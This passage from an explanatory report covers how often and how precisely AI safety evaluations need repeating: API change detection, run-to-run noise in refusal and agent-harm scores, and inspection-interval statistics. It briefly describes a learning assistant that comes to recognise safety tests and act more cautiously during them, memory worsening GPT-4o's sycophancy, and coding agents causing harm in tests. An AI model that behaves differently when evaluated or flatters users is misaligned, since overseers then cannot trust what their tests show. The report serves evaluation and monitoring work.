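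*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* provides more useful evidence of change. Every hour, Chauvin and colleagues sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities the model uses to pick its next token. These vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compared averages over neighbouring 24-hour windows. One letter is enough because most changes to a model affect its responses to almost any prompt. Gao and colleagues had likewise found that extra training on code changed how a Llama model continued Wikipedia passages.

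Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers and identified 37 suspected changes on 29 of them, or 15%. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected models with public weights, where customers might expect the most stability. Endpoints averaged 0.86 changes per year. If every endpoint changed at random at that rate, each would have a 35% chance of changing at least once between tests six months apart.

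These changes are only suspected, because the researchers had no independent record of what the providers did. They reported a change only when the difference between windows was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. When they asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers declined to give details and two did not reply. Nebius AI, one of the two that declined, said it makes changes regularly.

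Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use run-to-run variation to detect changes in a model. Their method needs only the model's text output, because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log probabilities. They search for prompts on which the model's two most probable first tokens are practically tied. At temperature zero, rounding and batching then make the model sometimes give one token and sometimes the other. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model begins to give the same token every time. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight (15%). Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely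 different model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), published in October, examined 36 endpoints for two recent open-weight models. Before testing its method, it set aside ten of them (28%) because they served heavily compressed weights, ignored the customer's temperature setting, or declared that they inserted their own system prompt. A customer who runs the same safety test on the same model at two providers may therefore be testing two different systems, though this count doesn't measure how often endpoints change.

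Log-probability checks are cheap enough to run all the time. At the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a year of hourly checks would cost 14 cents, compared with $332 for hourly runs of a 100-question mathematics test. An earlier project, DailyBench, ran a broad benchmark on five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Frequent benchmark runs are also poor at detecting this kind of change. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), auditors usually cannot repeat a benchmark often enough to distinguish a quantized model from the original.

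An alarm from a change detector shows that a model's responses have changed, not whether the model is still safe. The cause may be a harmless software upgrade or the loss of a safeguard. Chauvin and colleagues propose using alarms to start a fuller investigation, which would give outsiders a trigger they otherwise lack. But the three Claude Code changes of 2026 did not affect the API, so a probe of the API would have missed them. In September 2025, OpenAI also began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, which rules out one-token checks by that route. A dishonest provider could try to recognise the probes and answer them from the original model.

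### Systems that learn in use

The argument from frozen weights fails if a model keeps learning from its users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that adjusts its weights when people accept, reject or correct its suggestions. The assistant might pick up hacking techniques from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. It might learn that people who object to a refusal are usually legitimate users, and so refuse less. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions of a safety test and behave more cautiously in response. Its safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else it learns, so new learning can overwrite it.

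Such a system can need a new evaluation even when no one has updated it. If learning raised its violation rate by 0.1 percentage points a week, the rate would go from 5% to 7.6% in six months without triggering a rule that requires retesting after updates. The Initiative suggests "drift bounds", which would require a system to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested and would trigger a new evaluation if it moved too far away. This requires frequent measurement, but the system may learn from the test prompts how to pass. Testing a copy with learning switched off would prevent this, but each copy would soon be out of date.

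In January 2026 the Initiative wrote that learning of this kind had not yet arrived at scale in frontier models and was probably some way off. Features that let a model use earlier conversations do not count as such learning because they do not change its weights, but they can still change its behaviour. OpenAI found that memory made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

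### Audits that expire

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outside auditors monitor companies as well as systems, and it describes four AI Assurance Levels for how far the public can rely on the result. A first-level audit lasts from a few weeks to a few months and relies mainly on access to one system and on what the company tells the auditors. At the second level, auditors spend months gathering their own evidence and check that the model they examined is the one in use. At the third level, the audit runs for several years and includes automated monitoring for drift and undisclosed training.

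At the fourth and highest level, verification is continuous. Several independent teams would have full access to the company, with logs that reveal tampering, hardware checks and unannounced inspections. The aim is to detect deliberate deception, even by a company with ample resources. The report suggests that such audits might one day support an agreement between the United States and China. Continuity also matters here because a company that knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them, however good their tests are.

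Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level and several million dollars a year at either of the top two. When they wrote, they considered the fourth level infeasible but thought it might become possible in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

Their more immediate proposal is that audit findings should expire. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse or weaken when one of them changed materially. They acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold for a material change. If the threshold is too low, a company that updates its system every few days would never hold a valid certificate for long.

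Continuous monitoring also reveals little about dangerous capabilities. Brundage and colleagues warn that even the weeks of testing at their first level can miss abilities that emerge only with sophisticated elicitation, and an automated probe of the public system would find far less. If a model refused to write malware, the probe would not show whether it could have written it. The audit scheme therefore uses all three kinds of schedule. Auditors would review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, examine training runs, releases and incidents as they occur, and continuously monitor only what changes fastest, such as API behaviour, system configuration and the ways people use the system.

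## How much safety scores vary between runs

Periodic and continuous evaluation both have to allow for run-to-run noise. Some researchers measure it by counting the prompts whose label changes between runs, while others track changes in the average score. The first figure tends to be much larger, even when both come from the same data.

### Prompts that change their label

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled each response as refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 responses.

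These figures include the effect of changing the temperature setting as well as run-to-run noise. Fewer prompts flipped when the temperature stayed the same, with 13% to 24% flipping over five seeds at temperature 1.0 and 5% to 12% at temperature zero. Many flips were only between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average flip rate for the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

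The flip rate also depends on how many times each prompt is run. A prompt that draws an unsafe response 5% of the time has about a 10% chance of giving both safe and unsafe responses in two runs, and a 64% chance in twenty. A flip rate therefore means little unless the reader knows the number of runs.

Larsen also checked how often a single response to a prompt disagreed with the majority label. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened 7.5% of the time with all temperatures pooled, 1.3% at temperature zero and 9.7% at temperature 1.0. The error in a single run's violation rate can be smaller than these figures, because some prompts look safer than they are and others look worse, which offset each other.

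Labels flipped most often on prompts whose harm is debatable. With Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the copyright-related prompts were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses to each prompt had the same label. None of the 15 self-harm prompts were unstable. Scores on two tests of the same length can therefore vary by very different amounts between runs, depending on how many borderline requests each test contains.

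### Why the average moves less

When prompts flip in both directions, the changes largely cancel. If F prompts flip between two runs of n prompts, and each flip is independent and equally likely to go either way, the score changes by roughly

√F/n

In the earlier example of 400 prompts, 40 failed half the time. About 20 of those will give different results between any two runs, and (√20)/400 gives the same 1.12 points as the variance formula. A tester who compares the individual results will find about ten new failures and ten apparent fixes, even though the model hasn't changed.

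The best direct measurements for safety come from *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models as coding agents on 212 tasks. Each task contained a hazard, and automatic checks of files, logs and other records established whether the agent had caused harm. The researchers ran every task four times in each of four or five harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent). They counted only tasks whose harmless version the agent could complete every time.

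They found that 12% to 30% of the combinations of task and harness gave mixed results over the four runs. Yet each model's average harm rate had a standard deviation of only 0.4 to 1.2 points. These averages pool several harnesses, so a developer testing just one would see more variation between runs. For Claude Opus 4.8, the standard deviation would be about 1.3 points on the 190 or so tasks that count in a single harness, compared with 0.64 on all 769 combinations.

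Results on capability tests also vary between runs. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of agents that build websites, 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail when the same model ran twice at temperature zero. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle-physics software, 49 of 280 combinations of model and task gave mixed results over five repeats.

| Test | Repeats | Items with mixed results | Standard deviation of one run's average |
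|---|---|---|---|
| Coding-agent safety, Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 12% of 769 | 0.6 points |
| Coding-agent safety, Qwen3.7-Max | 4 | 30% of 964 | 0.6 |
| Refusals, Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0 | 5 | 24% of 876 | At most about 0.8 (calculated) |
| Website building | 2 | 12% of 980 | About 0.8 (calculated) |
| Physics software, ten models | 5 | 18% of 280 | 3.4 (28 tasks per model) |

The calculated figure for Llama is worked out as if each prompt that flipped had a 50% chance of either result and every other prompt always gave the same result. The website-building figure uses the formula above, divided by √2 because it describes a single run rather than the difference between two. The last row has the largest noise because each average covers only 28 tasks.

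The cancelling depends on items flipping independently. Potatmitis and colleagues found some support for this assumption when they ran each reasoning test 30 times. Luck that raised or lowered scores across a whole run explained only 0.6% to 1.2% of the variance in individual results.

Long agentic tasks may be an exception. In one *WatchPoint* project of about 20 tasks, the pass rate was 60% in one run and 25% in the other, a gap of seven tasks. If tasks flipped independently at the average rate, the gap would typically be one or two. This was the worst of 41 projects, but it suggests that an agent's early mistake can spoil many later results. A safety test that scores several actions from the same session could have the same problem, which would make its scores noisier than the formula predicts.

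*Jais 3* (2026), the developers' report on an Arabic language model, found that almost 90% of the model's benchmark results varied by less than a point across three seeds. The standard deviation was 0.2 points or less on the largest benchmarks but averaged 3.1 points on the benchmark that varied most, so a single figure for noise would be misleading even for one model.

### Which of the two figures matters

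An evaluator who wants to know whether an update has made a chatbot more harmful overall should look at the average violation rate. The number of harmful answers users receive depends on this rate, regardless of which prompts produce them.

Flips matter when the decision concerns a particular prompt. A developer might require that a model never helps with any of 50 especially dangerous requests. If it fails on one of them 10% of the time, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time, and five runs will miss it 59% of the time. A developer can also make the opposite mistake and attribute every new failure to the latest update. Staff who investigate each one will spend much of their time on prompts that were always borderline.

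Sometimes one failure in several attempts is enough to cause serious harm, for example when an agent repeats a task every day. Opus 4.8 caused harm in 19.1% of single runs, but it did so at least once in four runs for 25.4% of the combinations. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. In single runs, GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than Qwen3.7-Max, with harm rates of 59.9% and 59.0%. Over four runs it did better, at 67.4% against 73.8%, because more of Qwen's failures were intermittent. The comparison is approximate because the two models did not qualify for exactly the same tasks.

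### Small tests and retrained models

The average score on a test with few items can vary a lot between runs. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from eight Norwegian scenarios. In each scenario, an auditor (another language model) questions the model under test over several turns, and a judge grades the conversation on a five-step scale. The score is the average grade, scaled from 0 to 100. If one scenario goes from the best grade to the worst, the score falls by 12.5 points.

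The researchers ran each set-up ten times and measured how much the average of fewer runs differed from the ten-run average. For models with their safety training intact, the typical gap was 8.3 points with one run and 0.9 points with nine. They concluded that scores settle to within about a point by the tenth run.

That conclusion is too optimistic, because the nine runs are among the ten in the reference. If runs are independent, this overlap makes the nine-run average's gap from the reference a ninth of a single run's, almost exactly as the researchers found. On these figures, the ten-run average would itself typically lie about 2.8 points from the long-run average, and two ten-run averages of an unchanged model would typically differ by about 4 points. Gautam and colleagues want to use the test to compare models that differ by 5 to 20 points. Ten runs are plenty to detect a 20-point difference,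 but a 5-point difference could easily be noise.

Retraining adds another source of variation. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on two harmless question-and-answer datasets. They trained each model on each dataset five times with different seeds, then tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the share of requests the model complied with ranged from 73% to 82%, depending on the seed.

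Token sampling could explain part of that gap. With 440 prompts and a compliance rate near 78%, sampling produces a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so five runs of one model would typically span no more than 4.6 points. The observed gap of 9 points suggests that the training seed also had an effect, though this was the widest gap among dozens of comparisons. When the researchers retested a single model, its scores also varied more after the extra training than before it. Despite this noise, every recipe clearly made the models substantially more harmful.

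### Why temperature zero does not remove the noise

Even at temperature zero, batch size affects the order in which chips add numbers, and so how they round them. According to Thinking Machines, this happens because servers split sums differently to keep all of a chip's cores (its separate calculating units) busy. A large batch gives each core whole sums to do, but a small one would leave some cores idle, so the software divides single sums among them. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. One core working from left to right rounds each result down to 1000. If a second core adds the last two 4s separately, adding their sum, 8, to the first core's 1000 gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. A server that processed exactly the same batch twice would give the same answers, so the company rejects the common explanation that the result depends on which core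 finishes first.

Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model the same question about a person 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then eight gave the person's birthplace as "New York City" and the rest as "Queens, New York". The company then rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, and all 1,000 responses were identical. The rewritten software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a speed test on a smaller model. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes how the serving software SGLang built on the same method.

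Responses can differ in wording without differing in safety. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared responses to the same prompts at different batch sizes, always at temperature zero. On three models with 1 to 3 billion weights, the label changed for 0.51% of safety results and 0.14% of capability results. This difference seemed to show that refusals are especially fragile.

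Closer checks did not support that reading. One reviewer checked 63 of the apparent changes by hand and found that only 17 were real. The others were scoring errors, such as the software misclassifying a reworded refusal. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate of safety changes at about 0.16%, close to the uncorrected rate for capability. In a larger study of 15 models, safety labels changed about as often as capability labels. There were 159 changes towards refusal and 81 towards compliance. The rate of change ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models.

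Kadadekar also reran 55 cases that had flipped earlier. With the standard software, 22 flipped again, and with software unaffected by batch size, none did. This is good evidence for the mechanism, at least on the one chip type and one serving program tested. However, batching looks like a minor source of noise in refusal scores. At a rate of 0.16%, it would change less than one label in a run of 400 prompts. The models were small and only one person did the manual check, so the rate for a large commercial system could differ.

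Rounding is more likely to change a response the longer the response is. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes running the same four models twice at temperature zero, with at most one response in 100 identical between runs. Paired responses typically matched for the first 390 to 522 characters and then diverged. On reasoning tests, Potatmitis and colleagues found about as wide a spread at temperature zero as at 0.7.

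### How much the judge adds

In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined the open-source safety-testing software of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software did not set a temperature for its judge, so the judge ran at the provider's default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, disagreement on a single item reached about 50%, as high as if the judge had chosen pass or fail at random. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the disagreement, but even when Tamba forced the judge to pick its most probable token, the verdicts on one or two of seven items still changed between runs. All seven items were borderline, so the rate in a typical test would be much lower.

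Some responses were identical, character for character, so Larsen could estimate the judge's noise separately. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also ran at its default temperature. It gave different labels to 0.44% of identical pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B, a rate about eight times as high.

Other researchers have found judges to be very stable. In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), GPT-5-mini scored the same conversations three times for safety awareness, and the standard deviation was at most 0.07 on a scale from 1 to 5. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that its measures of judges' consistency varied very little over ten runs. Both results are based on figures that combine many verdicts, so the verdicts on a few items could still be random.

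In an experiment in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge marked 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of the marks for a single response rose from 0.07 at temperature zero to 1.01 at temperature 1.0. But the judge's average marks ranked the responses about equally accurately at every temperature.

Consistency also depends on the type of material being scored. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), a model marking at temperature zero gave 89% to 93% of structured answers the same mark in all five runs, but only about 10% of essays. Deciding whether a chatbot refused is more like marking structured answers, while grading a long conversation for subtle manipulation is more like marking essays.

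Some of this inconsistency is harmless. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that certain safety judges changed their votes even at temperature zero, and suggests this happened when two responses were about equally safe. It recommends repeating the judgement and averaging the results. This takes little compute, because the evaluator can store the responses and rerun only the judge. Repeating the judgement also shows how much of the total noise comes from the judge.

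### What repeats leave out

Most of these studies keep the wording, the harness and the judge fixed, but changing any of them can move a score much further than chance does. In tests by Feng and colleagues, GLM-5.3 caused harm at least once in four runs on 28% of tasks in one harness and on 77% in another. Opus 4.8's rate ranged from 21% to 29% across harnesses. A developer who switched harness between March and June could mistake the effect of the switch for a change in the model.

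The model that asks the questions (the auditor) can affect scores as much as the model that judges the answers (the judge). Gautam and colleagues varied the tested model, the auditor and the judge, and calculated how much of the remaining variance each explained after accounting for the other two. The tested model explained 52%, the auditor 28% and the judge 25%. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. When they added a stronger model as both auditor and judge, the auditor's share rose to 39%.

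Rewording the prompts has a similar effect. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores on their benchmark shifted with the system prompt, the prompt template and the phrasing of the requests. Their own experiments used only the basic English wording, so their error bands do not cover this variation. A later study, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), found that conclusions about the effects of extra training could change with the choice of benchmark or judge.

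### From small open models to frontier systems

The most detailed studies of refusals used small models, and Larsen leaves open whether larger ones behave the same way. The coding-agent results suggest that size alone does not remove the flips. Opus 4.8 had mixed results on 12% of combinations, GPT-5.6-Sol on 16% and Kimi-K3 on 21%, compared with 20% for a Qwen model with only 4 billion weights. No language model judged these outcomes, so judge noise cannot explain the flips. But the tasks tested whether models did software work safely, which differs from refusing a harmful request.

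Strong models' average scores also vary between runs. In *GateTruth* (2026), a test of chip design, three Anthropic models had standard deviations of 0.7 to 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. These are rough estimates because each model was run only three times.

The noise in a frontier model's refusal score depends mainly on how many prompts are borderline for that model. If it complies with an average of 0.5% of 400 harmful prompts, or two per run, the run-to-run standard deviation cannot exceed 0.35 percentage points. That is well below the 0.79 in the earlier example, but large relative to the score. If every prompt carried the same small risk, about one run in seven would have no violations and another one in seven would have four or more.

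Evaluators also have less control over sampling in some newer models. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer accept a temperature setting. The GPT-5 models in *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of automatic grading, required a temperature of at least 1. GPT-5 gave 13% of students the same total mark in all five runs, compared with 65% for GPT-4.1 at temperature zero. Evaluators who test such a model, or use one as a judge, have to reduce the noise by averaging more responses.

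## How many samples reveal a real change, and how to spread them over time

The number of responses an evaluator needs depends on the size of the change they want to detect. Detecting a rise in the violation rate from 5% to 10% takes far fewer responses than detecting a rise from 5% to 5.5%. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a true change of a given size. The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that the test detects with a stated probability, here 80%.

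### The smallest change two rounds can reveal

Suppose an evaluator runs the same prompts r times in March and r times in June, then compares the two averages. If a single run has a standard deviation of s, each average has one of s/√r, and the difference between them has one of √2 × s/√r. To keep false alarms at 5%, the evaluator reports a change only when the difference exceeds 1.96 of these standard deviations. For the measured difference to clear that bar 80% of the time, the true change has to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger. This gives

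minimum detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × √2 × s/√r

or about four times the run-to-run noise, divided by √r. In the earlier example of 400 prompts the noise was 0.79 points. Detecting a 2-point change then takes 3 repeats per round, a 1-point change takes 10, and a half-point change takes about 39. Halving the change quadruples the work.

The test can still find changes smaller than the minimum. It finds one 70% as large about half the time, and one half as large 29% of the time. Low power also exaggerates the changes the test does find. With one run per round, the scores must differ by at least 2.2 points to count as a change. If the violation rate has really risen by 1 point, the evaluator will miss the rise 86% of the time and otherwise report a change of at least 2.2 points, more than twice the true size.

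An evaluator with only two runs can estimate the minimum detectable change by counting the prompts whose labels differ. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, uses the formula 2.8 × √(d/n), where d is the share of the n items on which the two sides being compared disagree. In the 400-prompt example, about 20 labels differ between runs, so d is 5% and the result is 3.1 points, the same as the first formula gives for single runs. In the audit, a gain of 3.0 points from one technique counts as better evidence than a gain of 3.5 points from another, because the first technique changed far fewer answers.

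Miller gives a more general formula for comparing two models, A and B:

minimum detectable change = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B)/n)

Here σ² is a model's average within-prompt variance, K is the number of responses per prompt, and ω² measures how much the true change varies across prompts. The simpler formula leaves out ω², which is correct for testing whether behaviour on these particular prompts has changed. A claim about other prompts of the same kind has to include it. Suppose that after an update, a model always fails on 8 of the 400 prompts where it previously never did. The violation rate on the set has risen by 2 points, and enough repeats would confirm that. But another set of 400 might have contained 3 or 13 such prompts. Even with unlimited repeats, the 95% interval for the rise on similar prompts would run from about 0.6 to 3.4 points.

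In Miller's example, a test of 198 questions has a minimum detectable change of 13.2 points with one response per question and 7.5 points with ten. Unlimited responses would reduce it only to 6.6 points. Under similar assumptions, finding a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions, so Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000, which is far more than the usual safety sets contain.

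The minimum also varies greatly between tests. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical tests for language models, calculated it for pairs of models from a set of nine and found averages from 0.8 points on one test to 8.7 on another. An evaluator therefore has to measure the noise on each test before choosing how many times to repeat it.

Repeating the first round more than the later ones is worthwhile because every later comparison uses it. If the March round had only one run, no number of repeats in June could make a change smaller than 2.2 points detectable. With 20 runs in March, each later round needs 7 repeats to detect a 1-point change, instead of the 10 needed when all rounds are the same size. Over a year of monthly reruns, this reduces the total from 130 runs to 104, including the first round. However, if the first round's average is too high or too low by chance, it biases every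 later comparison in the same direction.

### Spreading 52 runs over a year

Suppose the evaluator can run the 400 prompts 52 times a year. The table shows what the evaluator can detect under each schedule by comparing each round only with the one before.

| Schedule | Runs per round | Minimum detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 13 | 0.87 points |
| Monthly | About 4 | 1.5 points |
| Weekly | 1 | 3.1 points |

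Weekly testing looks worse than quarterly testing here only because the comparison uses just the last two runs. Comparing thirteen weekly runs from before a change with thirteen from after it uses as much information as comparing two quarterly rounds, and detects the same 0.87-point shift. The evaluator also doesn't have to wait thirteen weeks. Four weeks after the change, comparing the four new runs with the previous thirteen would detect a shift of 1.3 points.

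In practice, the evaluator doesn't know when the change happened, so can't divide the runs cleanly into before and after. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which factories have used since the 1950s, deals with this problem. Each week, the evaluator takes the amount by which the score exceeds the baseline, subtracts a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, it is reset to zero. The total stays low while nothing has changed. After a real rise, it climbs week by week until it crosses a limit that triggers an alarm. The limit must be high enough to account for the added chance of a false alarm from checking every week.

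The next table compares average detection delays, in weeks, for the same 52 runs. Each schedule's limit is set to give one false alarm every five years on average, and the evaluator is assumed to know the baseline precisely. The CUSUM figures come from a standard approximation, with the allowance chosen to suit a 1-point change.

| Schedule | Half-point change | 1-point change | 2-point change |
|---|---|---|---|
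| Quarterly rounds of 13 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Monthly rounds of about 4 | 29 | 5 | 2 |
| Weekly runs, each judged alone | 82 | 19 | 2 |
| Weekly runs, accumulated | 22 | 6 | 2 |

Accumulating the weekly results recovers most of the sensitivity lost by judging each week's score alone. It detects a 2-point change about five weeks sooner than quarterly rounds do, and a 1-point change at about the same time. Quarterly rounds are still better for detecting a half-point change, because all thirteen runs in the next round come after the change, whereas weekly runs arrive one at a time. Monthly rounds do about as well as accumulated weekly runs for changes of 1 or 2 points. Testing every week and judging each score alone, which a dashboard with a red line encourages, is the only clearly poor choice.

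Work on factory inspection favours frequent sampling more strongly. Reynolds and Stoumbos fixed the number of observations per hour and compared taking them singly with taking them in groups. They concluded that single observations with CUSUM charts were best overall for both lasting and short-lived shifts. Charts that judge each sample separately did better with groups than with single observations, but still not as well as CUSUM charts with single observations. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2023), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, agree that charts that accumulate results, such as CUSUM, find small and moderate shifts sooner. They recommend also using a chart that judges each sample separately, since it is better at catching large shifts and isolated outliers.

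The case for single samples depends on ten samples costing the same whether an inspector takes them together or separately. JMP's *Example of CUSUM Chart with Subgroups*, a page of statistical software documentation, quotes a textbook by Montgomery that advises grouping samples only if there is "some significant economy of scale" or another valid reason. An automated refusal test has almost no economy of scale. It could run daily on the same budget, because about 57 prompts a day cover all 400 in a week. A dangerous-capability test has a large one, because a team that has spent a month building tools and recruiting experts can add another run fairly cheaply.

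Short faults are harder to find than these delays suggest, because they may end before the evidence builds up. A fault that lasts a week affects only one weekly run, and that run has an 80% chance of setting off an alarm by itself only if the true rise is about 3 points. Many of the serving faults described earlier lasted long enough for a weekly test to fall within them, but the test would still have missed a small effect on refusals.

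An evaluator can also collect fewer responses by stopping a run early. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses earlier models' results to choose the most informative questions for a new model. It updates the margin of error after every answer, so the evaluator can stop as soon as the margin is narrow enough. In the paper's experiments, though, picking questions at random sometimes worked better than the more sophisticated selection rules.

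### How long to wait between rounds

If each round has a substantial fixed cost, the evaluator needs to decide how many rounds to pay for. Engineers have faced this problem with equipment that can fail unnoticed, such as a standby generator. Kamins (1960), in *Determining Checkout Intervals for Systems Subject to Random Failures*, worked out how often to check military systems and compared periodic with continuous checking. According to Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, the best-known solution is by Barlow and colleagues, who balance the cost of inspections against the cost of leaving a failure undiscovered.

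Suppose a round costs c and takes place every T weeks, so testing costs c/T per week. Harmful changes happen at random, λ times a week on average, and each does harm worth h for every week that it goes undetected. A change is equally likely to fall anywhere between two rounds, so on average it lasts T/2 weeks before the next one. The total cost per week is

c/T + λhT/2

Lengthening the interval reduces the first term and increases the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

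T = √(2c/(λh))

*Inspection Policies*, a chapter in Nakagawa's textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, derives the same expression and notes that it has the same form as a classic formula for how long a shop should wait between stock orders.

Suppose a round costs $20,000, two harmful changes happen per year, and each does $50,000 of harm per week. The best interval between rounds is then about 4.6 weeks by the simple formula, or 4.4 weeks by the chapter's exact equation. The table uses the simple formula and rounds to the nearest $10,000.

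| Interval | Testing per year | Harm per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $1,040,000 | $50,000 | $1,090,000 |
| 2.3 weeks | $460,000 | $110,000 | $570,000 |
| 4.6 weeks | $230,000 | $230,000 | $460,000 |
| 9.1 weeks | $110,000 | $460,000 | $570,000 |
| 13 weeks | $80,000 | $650,000 | $730,000 |
| 26 weeks | $40,000 | $1,300,000 | $1,340,000 |

Testing twice or half as often as is best raises the total by only a quarter. Baker (1990), in *How Often Should a Machine be Inspected?*, found something similar for a machine that earns $1,000 a day while it works. Inspecting it every 4.66 days gives the highest profit, $906 a day, compared with $894 for inspection every ten days and $845 for daily inspection. An evaluator who knows the costs only roughly can therefore still choose a reasonable interval, though the six-month row shows that being wrong by a factor of six is too large an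 error.

The formula also explains why periodic and continuous evaluation can both be right, since the best interval depends on what the test costs. For the same rate of change and harm, an automated test that costs $200 should run about every three days. An outside audit that costs $300,000, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for their first assurance level, should take place about every 18 weeks. Much of the disagreement over frequency arises because people have different tests in mind.

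### Missed changes and false alarms

So far the formula assumes that each round finds any change that has happened. If a round finds it with probability q, the evaluator needs 1/q rounds on average, and the mean delay becomes

T × (1/q − 1/2)

University of São Paulo course notes give the same expression for control charts, and Kaio and Osaki's model of imperfect inspection also leads to it. With q = 0.8, the mean delay is three quarters of the interval instead of half. The best interval becomes √(c/(λh × 0.75)), or 3.7 weeks in the example, so noisy tests should run somewhat more often.

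This works only if the evaluator keeps comparing new results with a round from before the change. An evaluator who compares each round only with the previous one has one chance to catch a sudden change, because both rounds in every later comparison will contain it. The misses must also be due to chance. OpenAI's launch tests did not measure sycophancy, for example, so q was zero for GPT-4o's sycophancy. λ should therefore count only the changes the test can detect. If it can detect only half of all changes, the best interval rises from 4.6 to 6.4 weeks, and some of the money saved could pay for better prompts.

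Extra repeats raise q but make each round more expensive, so the evaluator should choose the interval and the number of repeats together. Suppose each round costs a fixed $14,000 plus $600 per run, and the changes that matter are 1 point on the 400 prompts. With the best interval for each number of repeats, the total cost is about $710,000 a year with five repeats, $550,000 with ten and $520,000 with fifteen. The best plan is about fifteen repeats every 4.6 weeks, which finds a change 93% of the time. Without the fixed cost, the number of repeats would matter much less, and small, frequent rounds would do about as well as large ones.

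False alarms, by contrast, lengthen the best interval. If a round has a 5% chance of giving one and each costs $40,000 to investigate, they add $2,000 to the average cost of a round. With q = 0.8, the best interval goes from 3.7 to 3.9 weeks. The effect is larger where investigations are expensive compared with tests. *An approximate optimal economic inspection interval* (Deeb and Hryniewicz, 2004) includes both false alarms and missed changes in a model of factory production. In one case, where investigating a false alarm costs ten times as much as an inspection, raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% lengthens the best interval by about 18%. Raising the share of missed changes from 1% to 10% shortens it by only 7%.

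### Where the formula fails

The least realistic assumption is that harm builds up steadily and stops when somebody finds the fault. This fits a chatbot that has become ruder quite well. But if a model gives someone working instructions for a weapon on the first day, finding the fault a week later does not undo that. When most of the harm comes at once, testing more often prevents little of it, and the money is better spent on testing before release or on filters that block the response. The formula also averages costs, so a 1% chance of a $100 million disaster counts as $1 million, although a company or a regulator might pay far more than that to avoid it.

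Few evaluators know λ, but the square root reduces the effect of a wrong estimate. If changes are four times as frequent as expected, the best interval is only half as long. Chauvin and colleagues suspected 0.86 changes a year on the average endpoint, which would give an interval of about 7 weeks, although many of those changes may have been harmless. For cases where the probability of failure is unknown, Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives a schedule that limits the worst-case loss.

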